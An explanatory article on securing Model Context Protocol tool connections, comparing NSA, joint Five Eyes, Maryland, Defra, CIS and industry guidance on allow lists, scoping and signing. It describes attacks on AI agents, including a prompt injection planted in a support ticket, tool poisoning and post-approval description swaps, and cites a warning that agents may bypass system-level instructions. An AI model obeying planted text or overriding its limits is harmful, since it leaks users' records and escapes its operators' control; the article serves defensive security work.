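# Security guidance for Model Context Protocol deployments: deny-by-default, scoping and message signing

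## What is the Model Context Protocol, and how can its tool connections be attacked?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to find and call outside tools and data sources. To let a language model search a database or send an email, a developer writes a program that offers those functions in MCP's format, and any application that supports MCP can then use them. Anthropic released the protocol as open source in November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). In December 2025 it donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol blog, 2025).

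Use of the Model Context Protocol has grown quickly. In July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Connections built with these kits carry private data, credentials and text that can steer a model, and in 2026 security agencies began to publish advice on deploying them.

### Hosts, clients and servers

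An MCP deployment consists of a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, such as a chat assistant or code editor, and a server is a program that offers tools. The host connects to each server through a separate client, a connector that the host creates and runs inside itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor, which creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when it then connects to a server for the local file system.

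The host is responsible for most of the security. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host controls which connections exist, handles the user's consent and keeps the full conversation. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers. This isolates the connections, but the model still reads material from all the servers in a single conversation, and several of the attacks on MCP depend on that.

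A tool is a function that the model can call through the host, such as a database query. Each tool has a tool description, which consists of a name, an explanation in ordinary language and an input schema listing the tool's arguments and their types. The server's developer writes this description, and the model relies on it to determine what the tool does and when to use it. Servers can also offer resources (data for the model to read) and prompts (reusable templates), but tools are the part that acts on the outside world.

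Hosts connect to servers in two ways. A local server runs on the same computer as the host and communicates through standard input and output, the text channels an operating system gives every program. It normally serves one client and, unless someone restricts it, runs with that client's privileges, so a bad local server endangers the user's computer. A remote server runs elsewhere, typically serves many clients, and communicates over the web's HTTP protocol, using a transport that MCP calls Streamable HTTP. The client usually has to prove its authority, often with a bearer token, which grants access to whoever presents it. A remote connection therefore adds a network path and a credential that somebody could steal.

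### One call from request to result

In a hypothetical city office, staff use an AI assistant to answer enquiries from the public. The assistant connects to three servers: a ticket tracker with six tools, a records database with five and an email server with three. The model has 14 tools to choose from. An employee tells the assistant to answer a ticket in which a resident asks about record 1180. This needs three tools: one to read the ticket, one to look up a record and one to reply to the ticket's author.

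First the model needs to know what is on offer. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool descriptions. The host pools all 14 in one registry and gives them to the model together with the employee's request. The model then produces the name of a tool and the arguments for it, in this case the tool that reads tickets and the number of the ticket. From there ordinary program code takes over. The host finds the client that belongs to the chosen tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the function and returns the text of the ticket. The host adds that text to the conversation. The model reads it, finds the number 1180 and produces a second call, which the client for the records database sends in roughly this form:

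```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "records_lookup",
    "arguments": { "record": 1180 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run a function. `method` names the operation, `params` holds the tool's name and arguments, and the server repeats the `id` in its response so the client can match it to the request. The `_meta` field carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, both of which the July 2026 revision requires in every request. On a remote connection, the client sends the bearer token in the HTTP header. The server returns the record, the host adds it to the conversation, and the model drafts an answer and calls the tool that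 sends it to the resident.

Programmers set the format, the routing and the function that each tool runs in advance, but the model chooses which tool to run next and with what arguments. The Model Context Protocol project's page on tools calls them "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them based on the conversation. In a conventional ticket system, a programmer would have written code to take the record number from a form field, fetch that record and send it to the address on file. Here the model works out the sequence from text that the resident partly wrote. The Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, gives this as a reason for treating MCP separately in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). The coalition argues that existing risk frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, whereas MCP puts a language model "at the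 center of security-critical decisions".

An attacker could plant another sentence in the ticket, asking the assistant to include record 2291 as well. If the model complies, the records database receives a second lookup from the same client. The lookup names the same tool, fits the same schema and carries a credential that the database accepts. Only the record number and the routine `id` differ. No field in the request shows who wanted record 2291 or which text led the model to request it.

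### What the protocol leaves to others

The employee could stop that lookup if the assistant asked first. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". It also concedes that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The US National Security Agency (NSA) quotes that sentence in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) when it criticizes weak approval procedures.

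This limitation exists because a server can check whether a request is well formed, but not whether the host showed the employee a prompt or whether the employee read it before clicking. A host that skips the prompt sends exactly the same message. The consent rule is also not binding as written. Under the specification's own convention, "must" binds implementers only when it is in capitals, and the consent rule uses lower case. The project's current page on tools likewise only recommends human oversight, stating that there SHOULD always be a person able to refuse a call.

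Consent, access control and data protection therefore depend on whoever builds the host and servers, and on the organisation that runs them. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, but it gives no count, so its report doesn't show how widespread the problem is.

### The attacks

Prompt injection is text in a model's input data that the model follows as an instruction, such as the sentence about record 2291. It abuses the conversation, where a resident's words and an employee's request both reach the model as text. The Coalition for Secure AI uses "prompt injection" only for the user's own prompt and calls planted text in stored data "resource content poisoning", but here "prompt injection" covers both. The coalition cites a demonstration that closely resembles the city office example, in which researchers showed that text planted in a support ticket could cause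 AI tools such as the coding assistant Cursor to expose private database tables through an MCP server for the database platform Supabase. The coalition attributes the result partly to excessive tools and privileges.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. The text reaches the model as soon as the host loads the tool list through `tools/list`, before any tool is called. An attacker can also tamper with the input schema, for example by adding hidden parameters or harmful default values. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning on a host connected to both a trusted server for WhatsApp and a malicious server. According to the NSA, the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's notice or approval. The attack required no direct connection between the two servers.

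The same demonstration included a "rug pull", in which someone alters a server or tool after a user or organisation has approved it. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. This attack abuses the protocol's support for updates, which lets a server change its tool list over time. A host notified of a change typically fetches the new list and passes it to the model. The NSA warns that such changes often require no new approval. A server's operator can also change the code's behaviour without changing the description, which a comparison of descriptions would miss.

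A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. The city office's assistant may read record 2291 but the resident may not, so the planted sentence relies on the permissions of the assistant's account. An incident can easily be both a prompt injection and a confused deputy attack. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term more narrowly, for a server that connects MCP clients to another company's service and logs in there under a single shared identity. If that server does not ask for the user's consent for each client, an earlier approval can be mistaken for approval of an attacker's client.

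Name collision occurs when two servers offer tools under the same name and a call goes to the wrong one. The attack exploits the host's pooled registry, which combines tools from several servers even though the protocol expects names to be unique only within a single server. If a fourth server in the city office offered its own `records_lookup`, the host might send it the resident's record number and include whatever it returned in the reply. The maintainers advise hosts to add a server identifier to each tool name, and warn against using the server's name for itself as that identifier, because another server can copy it. The NSA describes a worse variant, in which the software looks up tool names in public registries and loads an attacker's code.

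Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that an attacker who steals a bearer token from a client's storage or a server's logs can send requests that look legitimate to the server. If servers accept tokens issued for other services, one stolen token can give access to several services. In a replay attack, the attacker doesn't need their own token. They resend a captured valid message to repeat its effect, such as sending the resident a second copy of the reply. According to the NSA, MCP does not itself ensure that repeating an operation has no further effect, and developers may overlook this.

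Altered messages are requests or results that somebody changes between the client and the server. In the city office, an attacker on that path could replace 1180 with 2291 after the model had chosen correctly, or change the reply's recipient. Encryption in transit protects messages on each network connection, but not inside an intermediary that decrypts them, such as a gateway that inspects MCP traffic. The NSA points out that the protocol has no built-in integrity check to catch the change.

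Attackers can exploit ordinary programming errors in a server to run commands, read files or reach other people's data, without having to mislead a model. Software used alongside servers can have the same kind of flaw. Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers under development, accepted unverified input, which let attackers run code on the tester's machine by sending crafted messages (CVE-2025-49596).

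Flaws of this kind have also reached widely used products. The Coalition for Secure AI lists an error at Asana, a maker of work-management software, that in May 2025 let data cross between customer organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. It also lists a vulnerability in a WordPress plugin used on more than 100,000 sites. These figures count the organisations and sites exposed, not confirmed thefts. Both flaws were in live products, whereas the Supabase and WhatsApp cases were researchers' demonstrations. Of the 34 threats the coalition numbers, it considers 19 conventional, eight familiar but different in an MCP setting, and only seven specific to MCP.

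The attacks enter a deployment at different points:

| Attack | Where it enters | What it could look like in the city office |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Data that a tool returns to the model | The ticket contains a request for record 2291 |
| Tool poisoning | Tool descriptions in the answer to `tools/list` | An email tool's description asks for extra records in every reply |
| Change after approval | An update to a server or its tool list | The email tool's description was harmless when the office approved it |
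| Confused deputy | The permissions behind the assistant's account | The assistant fetches a record that the resident may not see |
| Name collision | The host's pooled registry of tools | A fourth server offers a second `records_lookup` |
| Stolen or replayed credentials and messages | Token storage, logs, or captured traffic | An outsider queries the records database with the assistant's token |
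| Altered messages | The path between client and server | An intermediary changes 1180 to 2291 |
| Code flaws | The server's own program code | The records server runs a command hidden in an argument |

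## Which government bodies have issued guidance, and what do they recommend?

Most of the official advice on securing MCP deployments is in two documents from spring 2026. One is an NSA information sheet about MCP itself. The other, by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers AI agents in general. Neither is binding, but the state of Maryland and the UK's environment department have made rules that their own staff must follow. Outside government, a non-profit organisation and an industry coalition have published guidance that anyone may adopt.

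### The NSA's information sheet

The NSA (2026) released its sheet on 20 May 2026 through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center, for organisations "adopting MCP in high-stakes or production environments". The agency has a particular duty towards US national security systems, the Department of War and the companies that supply it, but it allows others to share the sheet widely. It expects organisations to follow most of the advice using standard software, such as proxies, firewalls, and sandboxes that confine a program to part of a computer.

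The NSA's sheet is advice rather than a "baseline" of requirements. The agency sets no deadline or penalty and offers the text "as is". It uses "must" in places, for example when it tells organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted, but nobody has to report compliance.

The agency groups its concerns under eight headings, four of which deal with who may do what. Under access control, it objects that MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity. Implementations that do authenticate users often fail to separate permission to read data from permission to create, update or delete it. Under approval workflows, it warns of changes after approval. Under token and session security, it notes that MCP does not mandate how long a bearer token lasts or how to revoke one. Under misconfiguration, it gives an example in which a developer deploys a simple weather server without restrictions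 and somebody later repurposes it to handle sensitive data.

The other four headings cover data handling and the running of the system. The NSA warns that lax checks during serialization, the conversion of structured data into a form that programs can transmit, can let executable code through along with ordinary text. It also warns that agents can behave inconsistently. Two agents may interpret the same travel request differently because one of them links it to an earlier email, and an attacker can exploit this by preparing the context in advance. Poor audit logs make incidents hard to investigate. Finally, an attacker can exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, which operators may struggle to distinguish from normal heavy use. The agency based its guidance on the November 2025 revision of the protocol, so some of its concerns may not apply to the July 2026 revision.

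It then makes nine recommendations, under these headings:

1. "Choose supported MCP projects when possible." Many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. Organisations should look for supported ones, apply their strictest code audit and run servers locally where they can.
2. "Design for boundaries." Organisations should keep public and sensitive data apart, assign tools to one or the other, and filter outgoing connections.
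3. "Validate parameters." Software should check the inputs of every tool call against a defined schema, expected ranges and the context in which the call will run.
4. "Constrain and sandbox tool execution." Each tool should run in isolation, with only the access it needs.
5. "Sign and verify MCP messages." Developers can add cryptographic signatures to messages, which should also carry expiry times and protection against replay.
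6. "Filter and monitor output pipelines and chained execution." Software should check one tool's output for hidden instructions before another tool or agent uses it.
7. "Instrument for logging and detection." Logs should record the exact parameters of each call and the identities involved.
8. "Track and patch MCP related vulnerabilities." Organisations should keep an inventory of their agents and tools, with versions and patch history.
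9. "Scan local network for open or vulnerable MCP servers." Regular scans should look for servers that lack authentication, contain known flaws or run without approval.

The NSA's recommendations do not directly address some of the concerns it raises. It is concerned that a trusted server can change without new approval, but it does not recommend that organisations review a server again after a change. Its closest recommendations are the inventory of versions and caution with dynamic tool discovery, the feature through which a host loads whatever tools a server currently offers. It advises this caution unless the organisation can verify where the tools come from or check authorisation. The NSA also criticises MCP for not specifying how long tokens last or how they are revoked, but it offers little advice on tokens and mostly refers readers to a general standard on session management from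 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.

### The joint guidance on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers approvals and credentials in much more detail. The directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it around the start of May 2026, about three weeks before the NSA sheet. It is intended for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and most of its advice concerns agents built on large language models, whatever protocol connects them to their tools.

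The agencies divide the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour by agents, weaknesses in how components connect, and difficulty in tracing who or what caused an action. They illustrate each with an invented scenario. In one, an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets and look up account details, and connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. The agent receives broad access at start-up, and the system reuses that decision instead of checking again. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent can still reach sensitive account functions because nothing checks whether each request is legitimate.

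The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and that organisations keep a trusted registry of these identities. Systems should refuse any agent or key not listed there. A second registry should cover third-party components, and agents should use only tools and versions on an approved allow list. A central policy service should verify identity and authorisation "for each request" to avoid stale decisions. The agencies also recommend cryptographic signing of "authorised commands and instructions" and credentials that expire when a job is complete.

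Much of the advice concerns human approval. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it, and give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. For high-stakes actions, they suggest that several agents should agree before a person approves. More broadly, they advise against giving agents considerable power in the first place, writing that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The city office's assistant would probably fall outside that limit if the records it reads contain personal details.

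The joint guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks, but three weeks later the NSA, which helped write it, published a sheet advising organisations that use MCP in high-stakes settings. The sheet explains how to separate tools that handle health records or national security information. It refers readers to the joint guidance without mentioning the limit to low-risk tasks. The two documents are compatible if the sheet is for organisations that have decided to go ahead anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that many have, writing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. An organisation that reads only the sheet would not learn that the NSA had also advised against sensitive uses.

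For wider principles, the six agencies refer readers to existing frameworks, including the Zero Trust Architecture of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, a user or program is not trusted merely for being inside an organisation's network. The agencies present AI security as part of ordinary cyber security, so they expect organisations to extend their existing rules.

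Singapore began work on similar advice earlier. *Securing Agentic AI*, from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), is an addendum to the agency's 2024 general guidelines on AI security. A public consultation on the addendum ran from 22 October to 31 December 2025 (CSA, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*, 2025). The agency asks system owners to map an agent's workflow, identify where an attacker could exploit it, and then choose controls for each stage of development. The addendum includes worked examples, such as coding assistants and fraud detection. Like the joint guidance, it covers agents in general and is advice for system owners.

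### Rules for government staff

Maryland's rules are the more detailed of the two sets that governments have written for their own personnel. *MCP Server Security* (Bhatt, 2026), written for the state's Department of Information Technology, sets them out. The department first issued them on 15 May 2026 and revised them as version 2.0 on 8 September. They apply to state employees, contractors and other authorised people who use MCP with the state's internal systems, data or devices. They place no duties on members of the public who visit state websites with their own AI tools.

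Much of the department's "Guidance Card" is mandatory. No enterprise system may connect to an MCP server until the Office of Security Management has reviewed and approved the server, and staff "must only connect servers from this registry" of approved servers. To use a server that is not on the list, an employee has to submit a request. The office then considers the server's publisher, permissions, logging, vulnerability history and data handling, and assigns one of three authentication tiers according to what the server can do. The server's software packages "must be cryptographically signed". Staff may not install a server without the department's knowledge, and doing so on a personal device can lead to loss of access and disciplinary action.

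Bhatt comes closest to deny-by-default language in the rule on personal devices. Connecting an MCP server to state systems from an unmanaged personal device is "prohibited by default", even if the server is on the approved list. The office can make exceptions, but only in writing and case by case. Bhatt also writes that the office "will maintain" the registry, so it is unclear whether the list was already in use in September.

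The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) took a more restrictive position. In mid-May 2026, it told its software teams that MCP was "currently under review" and that "only designated pilot projects" could use it until further notice. The restriction may have changed since. Even in a pilot, staff may use only six approved servers: Azure, AWS, SonarQube, Atlassian, GitHub and Azure DevOps. They must review each tool call before it runs, and they may not give the assistant personal or client-confidential data without written approval from the project's architect and a central team.

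The two sets of rules bind only the people they name. A Maryland company or another UK department does not have to follow them but could copy them. They are useful mainly as examples of how an organisation can turn general advice into decisions, such as who approves a server and what happens to a request in the meantime.

Defra and the NSA disagree about where a server should run. Defra prefers vendor-hosted remote servers, because the vendor applies updates and the department gets central configuration and built-in audit logs. The NSA advises organisations to run servers locally when possible, and always to prefer a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of a leak. Defra keeps private data out of MCP altogether, which narrows the disagreement. An organisation that adopted Defra's preference for remote servers but not its ban on private data would be acting against the NSA's advice.

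The NSA gives the GitHub server as an example of excessive access, because users grant it blanket permission across their public and private code repositories. Defra approves the same server but tells teams to restrict its access to the repositories they need. Approval therefore allows staff to connect to a server, but somebody still has to decide what the server can reach.

### Guidance from outside government

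The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is a US non-profit organisation that publishes a widely used set of security practices called the CIS Controls. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide*, published on 20 April 2026, applies those controls to MCP. A CIS blog post about the guide, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, lists "Deny-by-default for new capabilities" among the guide's requirements, along with allow lists, registries, signed artifacts, and monitoring for changes in what a server offers. These requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow the guide.

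The Center for Internet Security (CIS) applies "deny by default" to new capabilities because it is concerned about changes after approval. If an approved server later adds a tool, that tool stays unavailable until someone permits it. This fills the gap in the NSA's recommendations on renewed approval. CIS also insists that a model's request is never an authorisation decision, and that the server or gateway must decide whether to carry out the call.

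The Center for Internet Security (CIS) wrote the guide with two security companies, Astrix Security and Cequence Security. The companies brought practical knowledge of the field, but they also have products to sell and helped decide what customers should do. CIS takes a more favourable view of the protocol than the NSA does. It calls a focus on "explicit permissions" a defining characteristic of MCP, with each capability "granted individually". The NSA describes a "flexible and underspecified design" and points out that components can process data without any required access control. CIS's description fits a carefully built deployment, but the protocol alone does not guarantee those permissions.

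The Coalition for Secure AI, the industry project that compiled the list of 34 threats, published its paper before the NSA sheet and the joint guidance. The coalition's governing board approved the paper on 8 January 2026, although it is still labelled "Draft". OASIS Open publicly announced the paper on 27 January in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). The paper's editors work at NVIDIA, Google and Anthropic, the company that created MCP.

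The Coalition for Secure AI uses stronger language than the government agencies, though it has no power to enforce its advice. It says organisations "must" keep allow lists of approved servers with documented security reviews, verify the signature on a server's code before installation, and block unsigned code from running. Its advice on permissions is more technical than the NSA's. For instance, it recommends removing write access where a task only needs to read, and using an extension of the OAuth authorisation standard that can limit a request to specific resources or tool parameters.

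### How the documents differ on the three controls

The table compares the six documents on default denial, scoping and signing, with the exact wording where it matters.

| Document | Status | Default denial | Scoping | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, information sheet | Government advice | Does not use "deny by default". Access that a server does not require "should be explicitly denied at runtime" | Tools should work within "strict resource and permission boundaries" | "Sign and verify MCP messages" |
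| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, joint guidance | Government advice | Does not use "deny by default". "Deny access for any agent or cryptographic key" missing from the registry; allow list of tools and versions | "Limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed" | "Require cryptographic signing for authorised commands and instructions" |
| Bhatt, Maryland card | Binding on state staff and contractors | Only servers on the approved registry; personal devices "prohibited by default" | "Minimum required permissions only" | Server packages "must be cryptographically signed" |
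| Defra, staff page | Internal rules; pilots only in May 2026 | "Do not use other MCP servers unless explicitly approved" | "OAuth2 with least-privilege scopes" | No rule on signing |
| Center for Internet Security, companion guide | Voluntary, from a non-profit | "Deny-by-default for new capabilities" | "Scope and audience restrictions" that the server or gateway enforces | "Signed artifacts and provenance checks" |
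| Coalition for Secure AI, paper | Voluntary, from industry; marked as a draft | "Allow-lists of approved MCP servers" | "Reduce scopes for least privilege" | "Mandatory code signing verification" before installation; signatures on returned resources where supported |

The documents apply deny-by-default to different things. Maryland, Defra and the coalition apply it to servers, the joint guidance to agents, keys and tools, and CIS to new capabilities. The NSA recommends something close to it for a server's access to files and networks. It also recommends that a proxy restrict outgoing connections to specific addresses and methods, but it does not ask for an allow list of tools. An organisation could therefore follow the whole NSA sheet and still let its assistant use every tool that a connected server offers.

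In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both allow lists and deny lists. A deny list can add a second barrier against actions the organisation already knows to be dangerous, but on its own it permits everything it doesn't name, which is the opposite of deny-by-default. The agencies also warn that an incomplete or outdated allow list can give an agent more access than intended, so organisations need to keep the list current.

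All six documents recommend scoping each server, tool or agent to the least access it needs, and they differ mainly in detail. The joint guidance is the most specific, because it limits access by operation and time as well as by resource. Defra asks for narrow OAuth scopes and regular token rotation. The NSA says more about isolating programs on a computer than about what a token should permit.

"Signing" covers at least two practices. Maryland, CIS and the coalition mainly call for signatures on software, which can show who published a server's code and whether someone has altered it since. These signatures do not protect against an intermediary altering a request while the server is running, for example by changing the requested record from 1180 to 2291. The NSA recommends signing messages, and the joint guidance calls for signatures on commands and instructions. A vendor that signs its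 packages satisfies Maryland's rule without addressing the NSA's recommendation.

The NSA is also less firm about message signing than its heading suggests. It writes that developers "can" extend the standard with signatures and that time-limited signatures can give extra assurance "when needed". It uses "should" only for expiry times, replay protection and binding a request to its time and context. It does not choose a signature algorithm or explain who should hold the keys, so two organisations could both follow the recommendation and be unable to verify each other's messages.

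### How much evidence the documents give

The documents contain much more evidence of attacks than of working defences. The NSA cites researchers in its description of the threats who demonstrated attacks on WhatsApp, GitHub and other connections. The only numbered citations in its nine recommendations are to MCP project pages (an archive of old servers, a list of current ones, a registry announcement and the documentation on tools), none of which reports a test of a control. The agency names four scanning tools but does not report how many vulnerable servers they find or miss. It is more cautious about security proxies built for MCP, which it considers immature and capable of only "partial mitigations".

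The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also gives no test results for the controls it recommends, and its five scenarios are invented rather than drawn from real incidents. The agencies acknowledge part of the reason, which is that methods for evaluating agents are still developing and can be sensitive to small changes in wording. They write that this makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

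Figures in the Maryland card measure how common weak practices are. Bhatt cites a study of 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys (long-lived credentials that developers often write directly into configuration files) and only 8.5% used OAuth. This supports the state's decision to restrict static keys but does not show how many attacks the restriction would prevent. Defra gives no figures, and the Coalition for Secure AI's chapter on controls explains what each measure should do without reporting a trial of it.

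Many of the recommendations have long been used in ordinary computer security, so the lack of MCP tests is not a reason to reject them. Checking a signature or refusing an unlisted server works the same way whether or not a language model made the request. Controls that have to recognise malicious instructions in ordinary text, such as the output filters the NSA recommends, are less certain to work, because they depend on what the text means and an attacker can keep rewording it until it passes.

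## How does deny-by-default work in an MCP deployment?

Under deny-by-default, an MCP deployment refuses every server, tool, action or connection that the organisation has not expressly permitted. Code enforces this by checking an observable property, such as a server's address or a tool's name, against an allow list. If there is no match, the code refuses the request, whether or not it looks like an attack.

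An MCP deployment can apply this rule at five points: when a user connects a server, when the host shows that server's tools to the model, when a tool description changes, when the model calls a tool, and when a server opens an outbound network connection. No single program controls all five, so an organisation usually has to configure the host, a gateway and the network separately.

### Allow lists and deny lists

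An allow list blocks a malicious server published tomorrow at a new address, because that address isn't on the list. A deny list written today would let the server through for the same reason. Omissions from an allow list are also likely to be noticed sooner. If an administrator leaves off a useful server, an employee can't do some task and will probably complain, whereas nobody may notice that a dangerous server is missing from a deny list until it does harm.

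Deny lists can also miss a forbidden action when the request is worded differently. Anthropic gives the example of an administrator who blocks `curl`, a program that transfers data over a network, in its coding assistant, Claude Code. The rule matches only the command as the model normally writes it, so it misses the same program called by its full path. Anthropic therefore recommends an allow list that restricts network access to permitted domains.

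The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both allow lists and deny lists in their joint guidance. A deny list is useful when the allow list has broad entries. In an example from Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, a company allows every address under `example.com` but denies `staging.example.com`. Claude Code checks the deny list first, and no allow list entry can override a match.

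Deny-by-default also depends on who can edit the lists. By default, Claude Code merges the organisation's allow list with the user's own, so a user can permit servers that the organisation did not. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to prevent this. Deny lists always merge, because a user who blocks a server only reduces their own access.

### Why the check has to be outside the model

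An allow list written into the model's instructions may fail because the model reads it alongside tickets and tool descriptions that outsiders wrote. A prompt injection that can make the model request a forbidden tool may also make it disregard the list. The model may also disregard the list without an attacker, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions" to achieve their objectives.

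Ordinary code outside the model compares a tool's name with the list and gets the same result whatever the ticket contains. This is why the Center for Internet Security holds that a model's request is not an authorisation decision. The model proposes a call, and separate software decides whether to carry it out. The joint guidance also suggests a second agent that validates new tasks against policy. This can add protection, but the second model also reads text, so an attacker might mislead it in the same way.

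The agent must not be able to change the list either, because a coding assistant with write access to its own configuration file could add a server. The joint guidance tells organisations to prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. For Claude Code, Anthropic considers settings installed on the device more secure than settings fetched over the network, because the operating system can protect the file from changes by the user.

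### Connecting a server

Security staff decide which servers to put on an allow list, and the host checks each server against the list before loading it. The host compares the web address of a remote server, or the command that starts a local one. If nothing matches, or if the host can't read a valid list, it should not load the server, so the model never reads that server's tool descriptions. This check stops servers that employees add without approval and malicious servers that imitate a legitimate one under a similar name.

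A server's name is a poor way to match it against a list, because the user chooses the name and could call any server `github`. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026), which announced server lists for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, describes matching by name as a convenience and "not a security control". Copilot converts web addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so a different spelling of the same address doesn't evade the rule. Claude Code requires a local server's command to match exactly, including the arguments and their order.

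Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists*, which covers companies whose developers use GitHub, distinguishes a registry, which is a catalogue of servers, from an allow list, which is a policy on which servers people may use. A registry that only helps staff find servers doesn't block anything. GitHub can enforce a registry directly, but its *MCP private registry enforcement* does not recommend relying on this. The enforcement matches only a server's name or ID, and a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file.

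Maryland, whose registry is also its allow list, treats a server as able to write data if reviewers cannot confirm that every tool is read-only, for instance because the documentation is incomplete. The agency or vendor that wants the server has to prove that it is read-only. Under Bhatt's card, a server that can write must use OAuth, while a remote server whose tools can only read data may sometimes use a static API key.

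MCP lets a server describe its tools' behaviour in optional annotations, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Maryland's rule is a cautious default that lets an unverifiable server pass if it supports OAuth and meets the other criteria, but excludes one that offers only a static key, whatever the business need.

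### Showing tools to the model

An approved server may offer more tools than the organisation wants to use. The host or gateway can check each tool in the `tools/list` response against a list of permitted tools and remove any that aren't on it before passing the response to the model. If it can't consult the permitted list, it should pass on no tools from that server. The check needs to include the server's address as well as the tool's name. Otherwise, a `records_lookup` tool from one server would match an entry meant for a tool with the same name on another.

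This filter reduces tool poisoning because the descriptions of unlisted tools never enter the conversation. It also prevents the agent from choosing those tools over listed ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker could get a tool called more often by writing a persuasive description. The filter doesn't help if a reviewer mistakenly approves a tool with a poisoned description.

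The Model Context Protocol specification also allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's credentials permit. This helps if the server is honest, but a malicious server controls what it sends, so the host or gateway still needs its own filter.

### Accepting a changed description

Version pinning ties an approval to the exact description that a reviewer read. An MCP tool's definition has no version number, so the organisation has to create its own identifier by computing a hash, a short value derived from the text. Changing even one character produces a different hash.

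When a reviewer approves a tool, the host or gateway hashes the whole definition, including the schemas and optional fields such as annotations, and stores the result. It must put the fields in a fixed order first, or two identical definitions could produce different hashes. Each time it fetches the tool list, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones. If a tool's hash has changed or can't be computed, the host or gateway blocks the tool until a reviewer has read and approved the new definition.

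Comparing hashes at every fetch is safer than waiting for the server to announce a change, because an attacker who wanted to change a tool quietly would not announce it. The Model Context Protocol specification also recommends (SHOULD) but does not require that servers supporting change notices send them, and only clients that have subscribed receive them.

In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server replaced its harmless description after the second use. A host with pinning would have detected the hash mismatch and withdrawn the tool before the model read the new instruction. The Center for Internet Security recommends this kind of check, which it calls "drift detection" and which compares what a server offers now with an approved baseline. Microsoft's *NSA MCP Alignment* (2026) states that the company's Agent Governance Toolkit detects silent changes by comparing fingerprints of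 tool definitions. The document is Microsoft's own assessment of its code and documentation, not an outside audit or a test in a live deployment.

A hash of the description does not cover the program behind it. For a local server, the organisation can also pin the software by including a version number in the permitted command. One of Anthropic's example entries names a package without a version, so it would still match after the package's author released a new version. For a remote server, the organisation usually can't inspect the running code.

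### Making a call

The model could still call a tool that has been removed from the list, perhaps after reading its name in a ticket, so something has to check each call as well. A gateway or the server can do this for remote connections. A local server exchanges messages directly with the host, without crossing the network, so the host normally has to check those calls.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires remote requests to carry the method and the tool's name in HTTP headers, so a gateway can read them without parsing the message body. The arguments, such as a record number, normally remain in the body.

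The following pseudocode combines the main recommendations into one procedure:

```text
decide(request):
    caller  = identity proved by the caller's credential
    server  = server's address or start command
    tool    = name of the requested tool
    version = hash of the tool's current definition

    result = REFUSE

    if all four are known and the policy service responds:
        if no deny rule matches
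           and an allow rule matches (caller, server, tool, version):
            result = PERMIT

    log(time, caller, server, tool, version, arguments, result)
    return result
```

The procedure refuses a call unless it finds a matching permission. It therefore refuses if the caller is unknown, a hash is missing or the policy service doesn't respond. Because the procedure runs for every call, an administrator's withdrawal of an approval takes effect from the next call, without a restart. The check on the caller stops an unregistered agent or an outsider with an unrecognised key. An outsider who steals the assistant's token would pass, which is one reason to limit what a credential can do.

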